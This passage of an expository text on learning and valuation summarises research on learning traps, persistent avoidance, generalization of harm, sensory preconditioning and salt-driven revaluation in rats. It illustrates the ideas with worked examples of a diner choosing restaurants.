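| On all bees | Meant to prevent the trap | 83.8% | 3.7% |
| On approached bees only | Random | 48% | 21.3% |
| On approached bees only | Meant to promote the trap | 40% | 42.7% |
| On approached bees only | Meant to prevent the trap | 54% | 28.9% |

Few players were trapped when they got feedback on all bees, whatever the order. When they got feedback only on the bees they approached, an unlucky order doubled the number of trapped players. The helpful order led more players to the correct rule than a random order did, but it also trapped more of them, so it did not clearly protect anyone.

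A trapped player can also miss a change in the world. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) changed which bees were dangerous after 64 trials without telling the players. Among those who saw only the results of their own approaches, 21 were using a one-feature rule that made them avoid the bees whose status changed. None of the 21 noticed the change, and 19 kept the same rule to the end. But 69% of the players who had found the correct rule noticed, because they were still approaching bees that had become dangerous.

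### Children and onlookers

Children fall into these traps less often than adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) used wooden blocks instead of bees. Blocks called "zaffs" set off a machine and earned a reward, while other blocks brought a penalty. A block's pattern and color together determined whether it was a zaff. Adults tended to settle on a rule that used only one of these features, whereas children aged 4 to 7 tried more blocks and learned the true rule better.

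Liquin and Gopnik considered two explanations. Children might draw different conclusions from a bad result than adults do, or they might draw the same conclusions but be more willing to risk another bad result. The evidence favored the second. When a block resembled one that had already led to a loss, children and adults alike predicted another loss, but the children were more likely to try it anyway. In a further study, children who saw the kind of evidence adults usually collect learned like adults, and adults who saw children's evidence learned like children. Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, urge some caution about that study because its participants also received explicit hints about the rule. The children's exploration also had a drawback, since they collected rewards less efficiently than adults even after they had learned the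 rule.

Rich and Gureckis tried to free adults from the trap by giving each bee unique markings, making the payoffs less predictable or hiding some features. According to Hayes and colleagues, these changes either left the trap as common as before or made learning worse in general. Hayes and colleagues instead tried letting people watch someone else.

In their first experiment, 174 adults played the bee game and got feedback only on the bees they approached. After 64 trials, 32.2% were following a one-feature rule. All the players then watched a virtual partner make 32 choices, without seeing its earnings, and returned to the game. Among the players who had been following a one-feature rule, nearly 40% of those whose partner used the correct rule had adopted it by the end, while 93.3% of those whose partner shared their one-feature rule kept it.

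The trapped players did more than copy their partners. In a second experiment, with 150 adults, some trapped players watched a partner who was trapped by the other relevant feature and who approached some of the friendly bees the players had been avoiding. About 30% of these players went on to find the correct rule, which their partner had never shown them. Players who already knew the correct rule were unaffected by a partner with a worse one. It appears that watching prompted trapped players to try bees they had been avoiding, and the rewards from those bees then corrected their values.

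In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) found across five experiments that watching a partner with the best rule helped a significant number of trapped learners escape, but most stayed trapped. In *How does social learning affect trapped learners?* (2025), the same researchers conclude that the obstacle was difficulty understanding the partner's rule rather than mistrust. Trapped learners who worked out the rule almost always adopted it, but many could not do so from the partner's choices alone.

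### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Avoidance that begins with real pain can last a long time. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published a study of dogs in a box with two compartments. A signal warned of a strong electric shock, which a dog could avoid by jumping over a barrier into the other compartment. After the dogs had learned to jump, the experimenters stopped giving shocks, but many of the dogs kept jumping at the signal for hundreds of trials.

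A dog that jumps in time finds no shock on the other side. It would also find no shock if it stayed, but it never stays long enough to learn this. In lookup-table terms, the dog updates its entry for jumping after every signal but never its entry for staying.

Peter Lovibond and colleagues tested the same idea in people in 2009. Their participants learned that certain colored shapes on a screen predicted a shock, and that pressing a button could prevent it. The experimenters then showed one of the shapes repeatedly without giving a shock, and let only some participants use the button. Participants without the button came to expect no shock, but those who had been able to press it still expected one when the experimenters later took the button away. The safe trials had not corrected their expectation because they could credit their safety to the button.

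A rival explanation is that safety itself rewards avoidance. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, trace one version to the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, whose two-factor theory holds that fear motivates avoidance and the drop in fear reinforces it. On this view, the dog keeps jumping because each jump brings relief, not only because it doesn't know what would happen if it stayed.

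Under the update rule, relief can explain how a dog learns to jump but not why it continues for hundreds of trials, because relief shrinks with every safe jump. Suppose the signal has a value of −10 because of past shocks, the effort of jumping has a value of −1, and the far compartment has a value of 0. The first successful jump produces a prediction error of −1 + 0 − (−10) = 9, a large positive surprise that could well strengthen the jump. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the signal rises to −5.5, so the next jump produces an error of 4.5, and the one after that 2.25. However, if the stored value of staying is still −10, jumping remains the better choice for as long as the dog never tests staying.

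Safety might instead have a lasting reward of its own, or the jump might become a habit that the dog performs regardless of what it expects. Experimenters can test these explanations against missing information by blocking the jump and presenting the signal without a shock, so that the dog experiences the outcome it has been avoiding. If missing information were the whole cause, the dog should stop jumping once it no longer fears the signal.

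Evidence for the missing-information account is mixed. Ball and Gunaydin report that fear and avoidance are more likely to persist together when rats can still avoid during the safe trials, as the account predicts. But some animals keep avoiding after their fear has faded, even if experimenters had blocked the response. This was especially likely in rats with extra avoidance training, which suggests habit. Similarly, in one study, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoided more than healthy volunteers after many avoidance trials, although skin measurements showed no difference in fear. Ball and Gunaydin add that fear sometimes returns on its own, and that an animal has little reason to give up a response that has almost no downside.

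Exposure therapy applies the blocking procedure to people. A patient deliberately faces what she fears in safe conditions, without escaping it in her usual way. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might touch a dirty object and then not wash her hands. Ball and Gunaydin consider reducing avoidance crucial to such treatment. In their account, avoidance lowers anxiety in the short term but maintains it over time, because the patient never learns that the feared situation is safe. Patients who keep avoiding after therapy may also be more likely to relapse.

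Therapy therefore supports the view that the missing experience often matters, and that supplying it can correct a value without changing the reward function. This evidence is harder to interpret than the animal experiments, because a therapist also explains, encourages and reassures. Correcting one value also may not end the avoidance, because avoidance can spread to similar situations. For example, a driver who crashed at one junction may give up driving altogether.

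### Optimism and the taste for novelty

A learner can weaken the hot stove effect by starting with high expectations. Suppose the diner begins as if she had already had one good night at the food truck, with a reward of +3. Her total starts at 3, so it must fall by four points before she stops. The chance of that is q⁴, or about 8.7%, compared with 54% when her total starts at 0. If she begins with two imaginary good nights, her total must fall by seven points, and the chance drops to about 1.4%.

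In this case optimism risks only a few points. Under the original rule, she could lose at most 3 points at the bad truck, where rewards are +1 or −3, before she gave it up. One imaginary good night raises the maximum loss to 6, and two raise it to 9. In return, she is much more likely to keep going to a good truck, which earns her a point a night for as long as she goes.

A taste for novelty works in a similar way, except that it depends on how often the learner has tried something. When the diner chooses a restaurant, she could add a bonus of 10/√n to its value, where n is the number of times she has eaten there. The curry house has a value of 2 after one visit, so it scores 2 + 10 = 12. The noodle bar has a value of 8 after 25 visits, so it scores 8 + 2 = 10, and she goes back to the curry house. If it now gives her 7 every time, she eats there eleven more times before its score drops below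 10, and by then her estimate is almost exactly 7.

Her estimate is now right, but those dinners earned her 7 each when the noodle bar would have given her 8. She has given up 11 points to find out that her old habit was best. If the curry house had been worth 10, the same bonus would have led her to a better restaurant for the rest of her life. She can't know in advance which will happen. For this reason, as Liquin and Gopnik note, most methods for balancing exploration against immediate reward explore heavily at first and less as the learner gains experience.

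Denrell and March found that less deliberate kinds of inefficient learning also help. A learner that adapts slowly, chooses imprecisely or remembers unreliably is more likely to return to an option after a bad start. For example, a diner who forgets which curry house disappointed her may try it again. The same weaknesses also make a learner more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

All these remedies assume that the learner survives its mistakes. Suppose an animal has found a new feeding ground that would provide one unit of food a day if it is safe. There may be a predator, and death would cost the animal the equivalent of 1,000 units. One visit would reveal which is the case. If the animal has 100 days left in which to use the feeding ground, the visit is worth the risk only if the probability p of a predator satisfies

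100(1 − p) > 1,000p

which means that p must be below about 9%. With 10 days left, p must be below 1%. A young animal therefore has more to gain from a dangerous experiment than an old one with the same chance of surviving it.

When mistakes can be fatal, a value that is too low may be worth keeping. Greggor and colleagues note that prey are more likely to flee from an unfamiliar predator if, in their evolutionary past, failing to flee did great harm and fleeing from harmless animals did little. Such prey will sometimes run from harmless things and miss some good habitats and foods. A bolder animal might discover these, but a predator might also kill it first.

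## How do people and animals value things they have not experienced?

An animal that flees from an unfamiliar predator is acting on a value it did not learn from being attacked. Similarly, a diner has some expectation of an Ethiopian restaurant even if she has never had a reward there. People and animals can estimate such values from similar things they already know, from the known parts of a new thing, or from knowledge of what the new thing leads to. Each method depends on an assumption about the world, and if that assumption is wrong, the value will probably be wrong too.

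### Confusing two things, or knowing the difference

Suppose a curry with a heat level of 5 once made the diner ill. She now expects some harm from level 6, less from level 7 and very little from level 9. A graph of her expectations would peak at 5 and fall on both sides. Psychologists call this curve a **generalization gradient**. They measure it by giving a person or animal experience with one stimulus, then presenting others that differ from it by known amounts.

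The diner might react to level 6 because she mistakes it for level 5, the dish that made her ill. Researchers call this perceptual generalization, and a label on the menu would stop her from confusing the dishes. Or she might taste the difference clearly and still expect similar dishes to have similar effects, which is value-based generalization. To correct that expectation, she needs to find out what level 6 does to her.

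Her average reactions may not show whether she is confusing the dishes or transferring value from one to the other. Suppose she expects a harm of 8 from level 5. If she mistakes level 6 for level 5 a quarter of the time and otherwise expects no harm from it, she expects a harm of 2 from level 6 on average. If she always tells the dishes apart but transfers a quarter of the value, the average is also 2. Her individual judgments are more informative, because confusion leads her to expect 8 on some evenings and 0 on the rest, whereas value transfer leads her to expect about 2 every time.

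### How far harm spreads

Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, looked for both kinds of generalization in a game about avoiding harm. Twenty-six volunteers played in a brain scanner and risked painful electric shocks, while 482 people played online and risked losing money. On each trial the player saw a flower-like shape, and the shapes differed only in how spiky they were. Dangerous shapes brought a shock 80% of the time in the scanner group, or a loss of 10 cents online, unless the player pressed an escape button. Safe shapes never brought harm.

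Escaping always worked, but for every five presses, the player received one extra shock or lost 10 cents at the end of the block, so pressing the button was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was above 20%.

Each player also saw four test shapes, which were slightly spikier or rounder than the two dangerous shapes and never brought harm. For the shock group, the researchers first measured how well each person could tell such shapes apart, then chose differences that the person could detect 75% of the time. Online players all saw the same test shapes, which the researchers based on average performance in a pilot study. The table shows how often players escaped and how strongly they expected harm when asked afterward.

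| Measure | Safe shapes | Test shapes | Dangerous shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes, shock group | 4% | 22% | 82% |
| Escapes, money group | 28% | 63% | 83% |
| Expected harm out of 100, shock group | 6 | 30 | 82 |
| Expected harm out of 100, money group | 21 | 63 | 81 |

Players in both groups escaped from the test shapes more often than from the safe ones, although neither kind had ever harmed them. In the shock group, however, confusing the shapes could by itself explain the average escape rate. If players mistook a test shape for a dangerous one a quarter of the time and otherwise treated it as safe, they would escape on about 0.25 × 82% + 0.75 × 4% = 23.5% of test trials, close to the actual 22%.

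To look for value transfer, Norbury and her colleagues compared three models of the players' choices from trial to trial. All three assumed that players confused a test shape with its dangerous neighbor 25% of the time. The simplest model had no other generalization. Another also let each outcome change the values of all the other shapes, by a share that shrinks with distance:

G = exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the difference in spikiness between two shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ (sigma) is the width of the spread. If G is 0.5, a prediction error for one shape changes the other shape's value by half as much as its own. In the same way, a prediction error for the noodle bar changed the value of the Ethiopian restaurant when the two shared a weight. The remaining model used one width for harmful outcomes and another for safe ones.

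The model with two widths fitted best. The probability that it described more players than either of the other two models did was 82% for the shock group and almost 100% for the money group. In the shock group, the average width was 0.752 for harmful outcomes and 0.028 for safe ones. In the money group, the averages were 0.695 and 0.057.

A test shape typically differed from its dangerous neighbor by about 0.07. At the shock group's average widths of 0.752 for shocks and 0.028 for safe outcomes, more than 99% of the change in the dangerous shape's value after a shock would carry over to the test shape, compared with about 4% after a safe outcome. A shape halfway across the scale would still take on about 80% of the change after a shock. These percentages come from fitted averages, so they are less reliable than the general finding that harm spreads much further than safety.

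Generalizing broadly from a harmful experience can still be sensible. In one experiment, a needless escape was equivalent to a fifth of a shock, whereas failing to escape from a dangerous shape led to an average of four-fifths of a shock. Prey may similarly benefit from fleeing harmless animals if a needless escape harms them less than failing to flee a predator.

The players had some chance to correct their values for the test shapes. Each of the four shapes appeared ten times, and a player who did not press the button saw that no harm followed. At the average escape rates, a player in the shock group would have seen about 31 safe outcomes, and an online player about 15. As in the experiment by Lovibond and colleagues, a player who pressed the button learned nothing about the shape. Both groups avoided the test shapes at a fairly stable rate in the later blocks. One safe outcome was weak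 evidence that a shape was safe, because even the dangerous shapes brought no shock a fifth of the time.

The high escape rate online is harder to interpret. Norbury and colleagues could not control the players' screens or how far the players sat from them, so the test shapes may have been harder to distinguish than intended. Some players may also have paid less attention than the supervised volunteers.

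The scans suggest that perception and value both contributed. Activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in learning about pain, and in parts of the striatum followed the model with value transfer more closely than confusion between the shapes alone could explain. But as the game went on, some players' visual cortex responded more similarly to the test and dangerous shapes. These players tended to escape from the test shapes more often and to be worse at telling the shapes apart the next day.

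### A peak away from experience

Learners sometimes react most strongly to a stimulus they have never encountered. This can happen when they have had bad experiences with one stimulus and good or neutral experiences with a similar one. Suppose the diner got ill from level 5 but has always been fine after level 4. The illness makes her expect harm from nearby levels, and the safe meals reduce that expectation. The table uses invented figures for both effects. Each effect shrinks with distance from the level that produced it, and the last column shows the difference between them.

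| Heat level | Harm carried over from level 5 | Safety carried over from level 4 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The diner expects the most harm from level 6, which she has never eaten, because it is close to level 5, the bad dish, but further from the safe one. Psychologists call this movement of the peak from level 5 to level 6 **peak shift**. Mistaking level 6 for level 5 cannot explain it, because she would then expect no more harm from level 6 than from level 5.

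Norbury and her colleagues arranged their shapes to detect this effect, with one dangerous shape close to the safe shape and the other further away. They report that players escaped more often from the test shapes on one side than on the other, and that only the models with value transfer could produce this difference.

### Expecting worse than anything met

Players in the shock game could find out that the test shapes were harmless. Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, ran a test without feedback. They asked 140 people online to imagine a space mission among flowers that might scream. In each of six rounds, participants learned about one flower of medium spikiness, and a recorded scream followed it 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They then rated how likely this flower and eight new ones were to scream. Four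 of the new flowers were spikier and four were rounder, in steps the participant could detect either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants knew they would hear no screams during the ratings.

About 45% of the gradients were bell-shaped, with the highest ratings for the familiar flower and lower ones on both sides. The other 55% rose steadily across the range. In these rounds, the participant rated some new flowers as more dangerous than the only one they had heard scream. Ratings averaged 47 out of 100 in the rising gradients and 26 in the bell-shaped ones. After the experiment, 76% of participants with mostly rising gradients said they had worried about an even more dangerous flower, compared with 21% of those with mostly bell-shaped ones.

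Peak shift from a nearby safe stimulus cannot explain the rising gradients, because participants never learned about a safe flower. They seem to have adopted a rule, such as "the spikier, the more dangerous". Their experience gave them no reason to prefer that rule to its opposite, since they had heard only the medium flower scream. Some participants expected the worst from the spikiest flower and others from the roundest. The two learners likewise fitted the noodle bar perfectly but disagreed about the Ethiopian restaurant.

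Verra and colleagues used individual ratings to separate confusion from value transfer. Participants who confuse two flowers should sometimes rate the new one as highly as the familiar one and sometimes rate it 0, while those who transfer value should give it intermediate ratings. The confusion model fitted best in 15% of gradients, and the value model in the other 85%.

That comparison partly reflects how common rising gradients were, since the confusion model cannot produce them. The value model best fitted 447 rising gradients. Among the other 393 gradients, the confusion model gave the better fit for 128, or about a third. So misperception is a substantial cause of bell-shaped gradients, although not the main one. Making the flowers harder to distinguish also widened the gradients. The researchers acknowledge that asking how likely each flower was to scream may have encouraged participants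 to reason about value.

People differ in how far they transfer value, and anxiety explains a little of the difference. Participants with higher trait anxiety, a general tendency to feel anxious, gave somewhat higher ratings, especially to the flowers least like the familiar one. The value model also fitted their ratings better relative to the confusion model, but the correlation was only 0.10, so anxiety accounted for about 1% of the variation in relative fit. The study found no evidence that anxious participants were worse at telling the flowers apart. They were also not significantly more likely to produce rising gradients, although the researchers had thought they might be.

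The online version of the earlier game, which used no shocks, gave a similar result. When trait anxiety was one standard deviation higher, the spread of value from harmful outcomes was about 11% wider. The spread from safe outcomes was not significantly related to any of the questionnaires. Both studies suggest that anxious people transfer more bad value, rather than see less clearly. But neither study establishes that this holds for anxiety disorders, and Verra and colleagues recruited only people without a current diagnosis of mental illness.

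Similarity is a good guide if the feature the learner attends to affects the outcome, and if small differences in that feature have small effects. A curry's heat may well predict whether it will upset the diner's stomach, but the color of the bowl will not. In the shock game, similarity misled players because the researchers had designed harmless shapes to resemble dangerous ones.

The learner can discover such an error only by approaching the new thing without escaping. Rising gradients make this particularly unlikely because the things furthest from her experience have the worst values, so she has the strongest reason to avoid what she knows least about.

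### Adding up familiar parts

A new thing may have familiar parts. The diner has never eaten tea-flavored jelly, but she has had tea and jelly separately. In 2013, neuroscientists at University College London and the University of Oxford published a study of how people value such foods. They created 13 new foods, each from two familiar ingredients, including tea jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen participants could look at the foods but not taste or smell them. The participants chose between pairs of the foods in a brain scanner, and an auction afterward measured how much they valued each one.

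Participants had no stored value for tea jelly, so the researchers suspected that they were imagining tea and jelly together. To test this, the researchers used the fact that a brain region responds less strongly when something activates the same cells twice in quick succession. If people use their memory of tea to imagine tea jelly, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after imagining tea than just after imagining avocado. Participants had learned abstract symbols for the foods, so the researchers could prompt them to imagine each food without showing a picture.

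Early in the experiment, the response was indeed weaker after a related ingredient, both in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps represent value, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In the medial prefrontal cortex, imagining jelly also weakened the response to tea, although participants had never tasted the two together. Imagining the ingredients together had apparently linked them in the brain. The link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more.

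Another 20 people tasted each new food once before they entered the scanner. Their brains showed less sign of constructing the food from its ingredients. The reduction was clear in the hippocampus and of borderline significance in the medial prefrontal cortex. They seem to have relied on that single taste instead. However, the signs of construction also faded over time in people who had not tasted the foods, while their brain activity continued to reflect the values of the foods they chose. The researchers suggest that repeatedly imagining a food can train a stored value much as experience does. If they are right, a person may form a settled opinion of tea jelly without ever tasting it.

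The experiment shows how people build a value but provides little evidence about whether that value is accurate. The two groups did not differ significantly in the average value they gave the new foods in this part of the study. This result is consistent with accurate guesses, but the groups were small, and averages can agree even if many individuals are wrong.

Adding up the values of the parts relies on the same assumption as the diner's separate weights for spice and noodles, so it fails when the parts interact. For example, she may like both orange juice and mint toothpaste, but juice tastes bitter just after she has brushed her teeth. She could drink juice every morning and brush her teeth every night without discovering this.

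### Following a chain of events

A learner can also value something new because she knows what it leads to. Suppose a bell rings in the square each morning just before a yellow van arrives. The diner notices this but has no interest in the bell or the van. Months later she buys dumplings from the same van on the other side of town and gets a reward of 8. The next time she hears the bell, she walks to the square.

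The update rule for learned values does not explain why she goes. When she first heard the bell, the van had a value of 0, so her prediction error was 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the bell's value stayed at 0. The dumplings later raised the van's value, but she did not hear the bell that day, so the bell's stored value did not change. To expect dumplings in the square, she has to combine her world model's knowledge that the van follows the bell with what she has since learned about the van. If she now values the van at 8, she can infer a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the bell.

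Psychologists study this kind of inference with a procedure called **sensory preconditioning**. An animal first experiences two neutral cues, A and then B, in close succession. Next, the experimenters pair B with food, without A. Finally, they present A. Animals that have linked the cues respond to A as if they expect food, although food has never followed it.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Supports Behavior and Learning Using Inferred but not Cached Values*, Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) distinguish a cached value, which an animal has stored from earlier experience, from an inferred value, which it works out when needed. They found that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, is critical for both behavior and learning when an animal must infer a value, but not when a cached one is enough. Damage to this region would therefore leave the diner able to use her stored value for the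 van but unable to work out why the bell matters.

Alternatively, A might acquire a cached value of its own, for instance because B reminds the animal of A while it is eating. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) rejects this explanation. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) also provide evidence against it in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*. After their rats had learned to respond to A, the researchers made the food less desirable. The rats then responded less to A, so their response depended on the food's current value to them.

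In the same study, other rats had their orbitofrontal cortex silenced while they first experienced A and B together, and they later did not respond to A at all. The region therefore helps rats learn the link between the cues, even before either cue has been paired with food. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, had already recorded cells there whose activity reflected the pairing at this early stage. According to the review *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning*, damaging or silencing the perirhinal cortex, which lies near the hippocampus, also abolished the effect.

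People make similar inferences. In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* (2020), participants predicted rewards from cues that had never directly preceded one. When such a cue appeared, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about both the missing cue that linked it to the reward and the reward itself. Communication between this region and the hippocampus also seemed to increase.

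Like planning with a learned model, this kind of inference can find a new way to reach a familiar outcome, but it cannot determine the value of an unfamiliar one. Both examples involved familiar outcomes, since the rats had already eaten the food and the diner had already eaten the dumplings.

An inferred value is accurate if every link in the chain holds and the learner has the right value for the outcome at the end. Longer chains are less likely to hold. If each of five links independently holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds only 59% of the time.

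A learner can check a link without receiving any reward. When the diner hears the bell, she can look out of her window to see whether the van comes. If it does not, she can correct her world model without eating anything. Evidence that dopamine in rats also tracks prediction errors about cues with no value is consistent with this kind of learning. But if the van has a new cook, looking out of the window will not help, and she has to taste the dumplings again.

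### The option left behind

People may also change how much they value an option they rejected, even though they have learned nothing new about it. *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* (2023) gives the example of a commuter who chooses between a bus and a train on the first day of a new job. If she takes the bus, she does not find out what the train would have been like, but she might still think better of the train after a bad bus ride.

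Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, tested this in five experiments with 612 people in total. Participants played art dealers who chose one painting from each of several pairs and wrote down their reasons. After making all their choices, they learned whether each painting they had bought made a profit at auction, but learned nothing about the paintings they had rejected.

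The researchers then asked participants to choose the more valuable of two paintings. In the main experiment, with 235 people, participants who saw two paintings they had bought picked the profitable one 92% of the time. When they saw two paintings they had rejected, they picked the painting that had been paired with a profitable one only 43% of the time. They therefore tended to prefer a rejected painting if the one they had bought instead had not made a profit.

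Participants' direct estimates followed the same pattern. They thought that 39% of the rejected paintings would have made a profit when the chosen painting in the pair had made one, and 54% when it had not. The instructions had not suggested that the results for paired paintings were connected. Only 22 of the 235 participants said they had assumed that a rejected painting would do well if the chosen one did badly. Excluding them raised the figure of 43% only to 45%, so a conscious rule does not explain most of the effect. The same bias appeared in all the other experiments.

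Sensory preconditioning usually has the opposite result. When people have simply seen two items together, they tend to prefer the item whose partner later brought a reward. Biderman and Shohamy suggest that choosing between two options contrasts them in memory. Participants who remembered the pairs better showed a stronger bias, but this correlation does not prove that memory caused the bias. When the researchers showed some pairs six times rather than twice, participants remembered those pairs better but did not become more biased. Every pair involved a choice, so the experiments could not show whether the effect requires choosing.

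The inference is sound if one option tends to do well when the other does badly. For example, if two restaurants compete for the same talented cook, a decline at one may be a sign that the other has improved. But if they buy their fish from the same market, a bad fish dinner at one is a reason to expect a bad one at the other. Biderman and Shohamy gave participants no evidence of either kind of relationship. Participants could have discovered a mistake about a rejected painting only by seeing how it sold.

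If the same bias operates outside the laboratory, it could either weaken or strengthen the habits that keep wrong values in place. Suppose the diner considers the Ethiopian restaurant one Friday but chooses the noodle bar. A bad bowl of noodles might raise her opinion of the Ethiopian restaurant, and she might try it the following week. A good bowl might lower her opinion of it, making her less likely ever to go.

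## Can innate reward circuits judge an outcome before it is experienced?

When the diner changes her mind about a restaurant she has never visited, she is still drawing on rewards she received elsewhere. Rats, however, have started to want salt that had only ever been bad for them, before trying it again. A learner with only the rewards it had received to go on could not do this. The salt experiment is the strongest biological challenge to the argument that received rewards cannot determine the value of an outcome the learner has not reached.

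Psychologists call it **revaluation** when a change in the body alters what an outcome is worth and the value of a cue or an action changes to match. In the salt experiment, revaluation happened before the rats had any new experience of the outcome. But in other experiments, rats that pressed levers for food did not adjust to a change in hunger until they had eaten the food at their new level of hunger.

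### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. The rats sometimes received a solution three times as salty as seawater, which they would not have drunk by choice. Just before the salt arrived, a metal lever always slid out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall and a different sound came before sugar solution. No solution followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

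The twelve rats in this test learned over at least 50 pairings to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium loss. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had presumably never experienced it. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without giving any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

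The other levers helped rule out general excitement as the cause. The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to see a metal lever as attractive, but that would not explain why the rats' response changed only for the salt lever.

Later the same day, the researchers gave the rats the salt again. The rats licked their lips and paws, a sign that a rat likes a taste, about 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Yet the lever was no more attractive after these tastes than before. Several days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution again.

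The update rule for learned values instead predicts that the rat will avoid the salt lever until it has tasted salt while low on sodium. Suppose training gives the lever a value of −8, and salt would bring a reward of 8 now that the rat is low on sodium. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first new taste would raise the lever's value to 0 and the second would raise it to 4. Before the first taste, the value would still be −8. Storing separate values for "lever, normal sodium" and "lever, low sodium" would not help, because the rat has never had a chance to update the second one.

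Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats to look for the brain regions involved. They measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. Rats that saw the salt lever while low on sodium had about 1,700% more Fos than normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in motivation. The increase was more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine cells. Low sodium without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

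These percentages are rough because the 21 rats were divided among four conditions. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, for example, was more than threefold but not statistically significant. Fos also marks where cells were active without identifying which of them computed that salt had become desirable.

The behavioral result fits findings reported since the 1960s that rats suddenly in need of salt return to places where they once found it, or drink more of an almond or banana solution that had previously come with salt. Those rats might only have been looking for relief from an unpleasant state. Robinson and Berridge added evidence that the cue itself becomes attractive, even if it had strongly repelled the animal before.

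### Food that rats must taste again

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine are best known for experiments in which rats seem unable to do what the salt-deprived rats did. In one, Dickinson and a colleague trained hungry rats to press a lever for either food pellets or sugar water. They then made the rats thirsty and let them press the lever without receiving anything. Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but the rats that had worked for sugar water pressed no more than those that had worked for pellets.

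But if the rats had previously consumed both foods while thirsty, those that had worked for sugar water pressed more. Dickinson and Balleine call this **incentive learning**, which happens when an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. The rats could do this without a lever present, so they were learning about the sugar water rather than practicing the action.

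The same thing happens when hunger decreases. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and the test. Rats trained with little hunger did not press more when they became hungrier, unless they had eaten the food while hungry.

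Incentive learning appears to leave a memory that the rat uses later. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a region of rats' brains that processes taste. The rats still learned to press levers and pull chains for food. After they had eaten their fill of one food, the damage made them slower to abandon the action that earned it, but only in tests without food. When food was present, they could apparently judge it by taste instead of relying on the memory.

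Rats do not always need incentive learning. After very long training, full rats pressed the lever somewhat less than hungry ones, whether or not they had eaten the food while full. Another laboratory failed to reproduce the thirst result with a weaker sugar solution, and so did Dickinson and Balleine when they tried it. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. If so, the rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

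Salt does not seem to be an exception either. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and a colleague gave rats both salt water and plain water in the same cage. Some rats pressed a lever for the salt water and got the plain water for free, and the others did the reverse. When the researchers later made the rats low on sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Rats that had received more salt water in the cage pressed more, whether or not pressing had produced it. The need for salt seems to have energized the rats in a place where they had tasted it, without raising the value of the action that had earned it.

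### Cues and actions

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain the contrast by distinguishing Pavlovian responses from instrumental actions. A cue triggers a **Pavlovian** response, such as salivating at the smell of bread, whether or not the response does any good. An animal performs an **instrumental** action, such as walking to the bakery, because of its consequences. The rats that gnawed the salt lever were making a Pavlovian response, since the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. The rats in the incentive-learning experiments were performing an instrumental action.

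Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt result is incompatible with the common earlier assumption that Pavlovian cues simply carry stored values. A stored value of −8 contains no record of whether salt, a bitter taste or an electric shock made the cue bad, so a rat with only that value could not know that low sodium was relevant. The rats must have expected a salty taste specifically, and their brains must have evaluated it according to the body's current needs.

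A formula that Berridge and others published in 2009 shows why a rat needs to know what a cue predicts. In one version, the value of a cue is its learned value plus log κ, where κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −8 and log κ rises to 12, the lever's value becomes 4, so the rat approaches it. But if the same κ applied to every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 12, making it more attractive than the salt lever. The rats ignored the third lever, so κ must depend on what each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge accept that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

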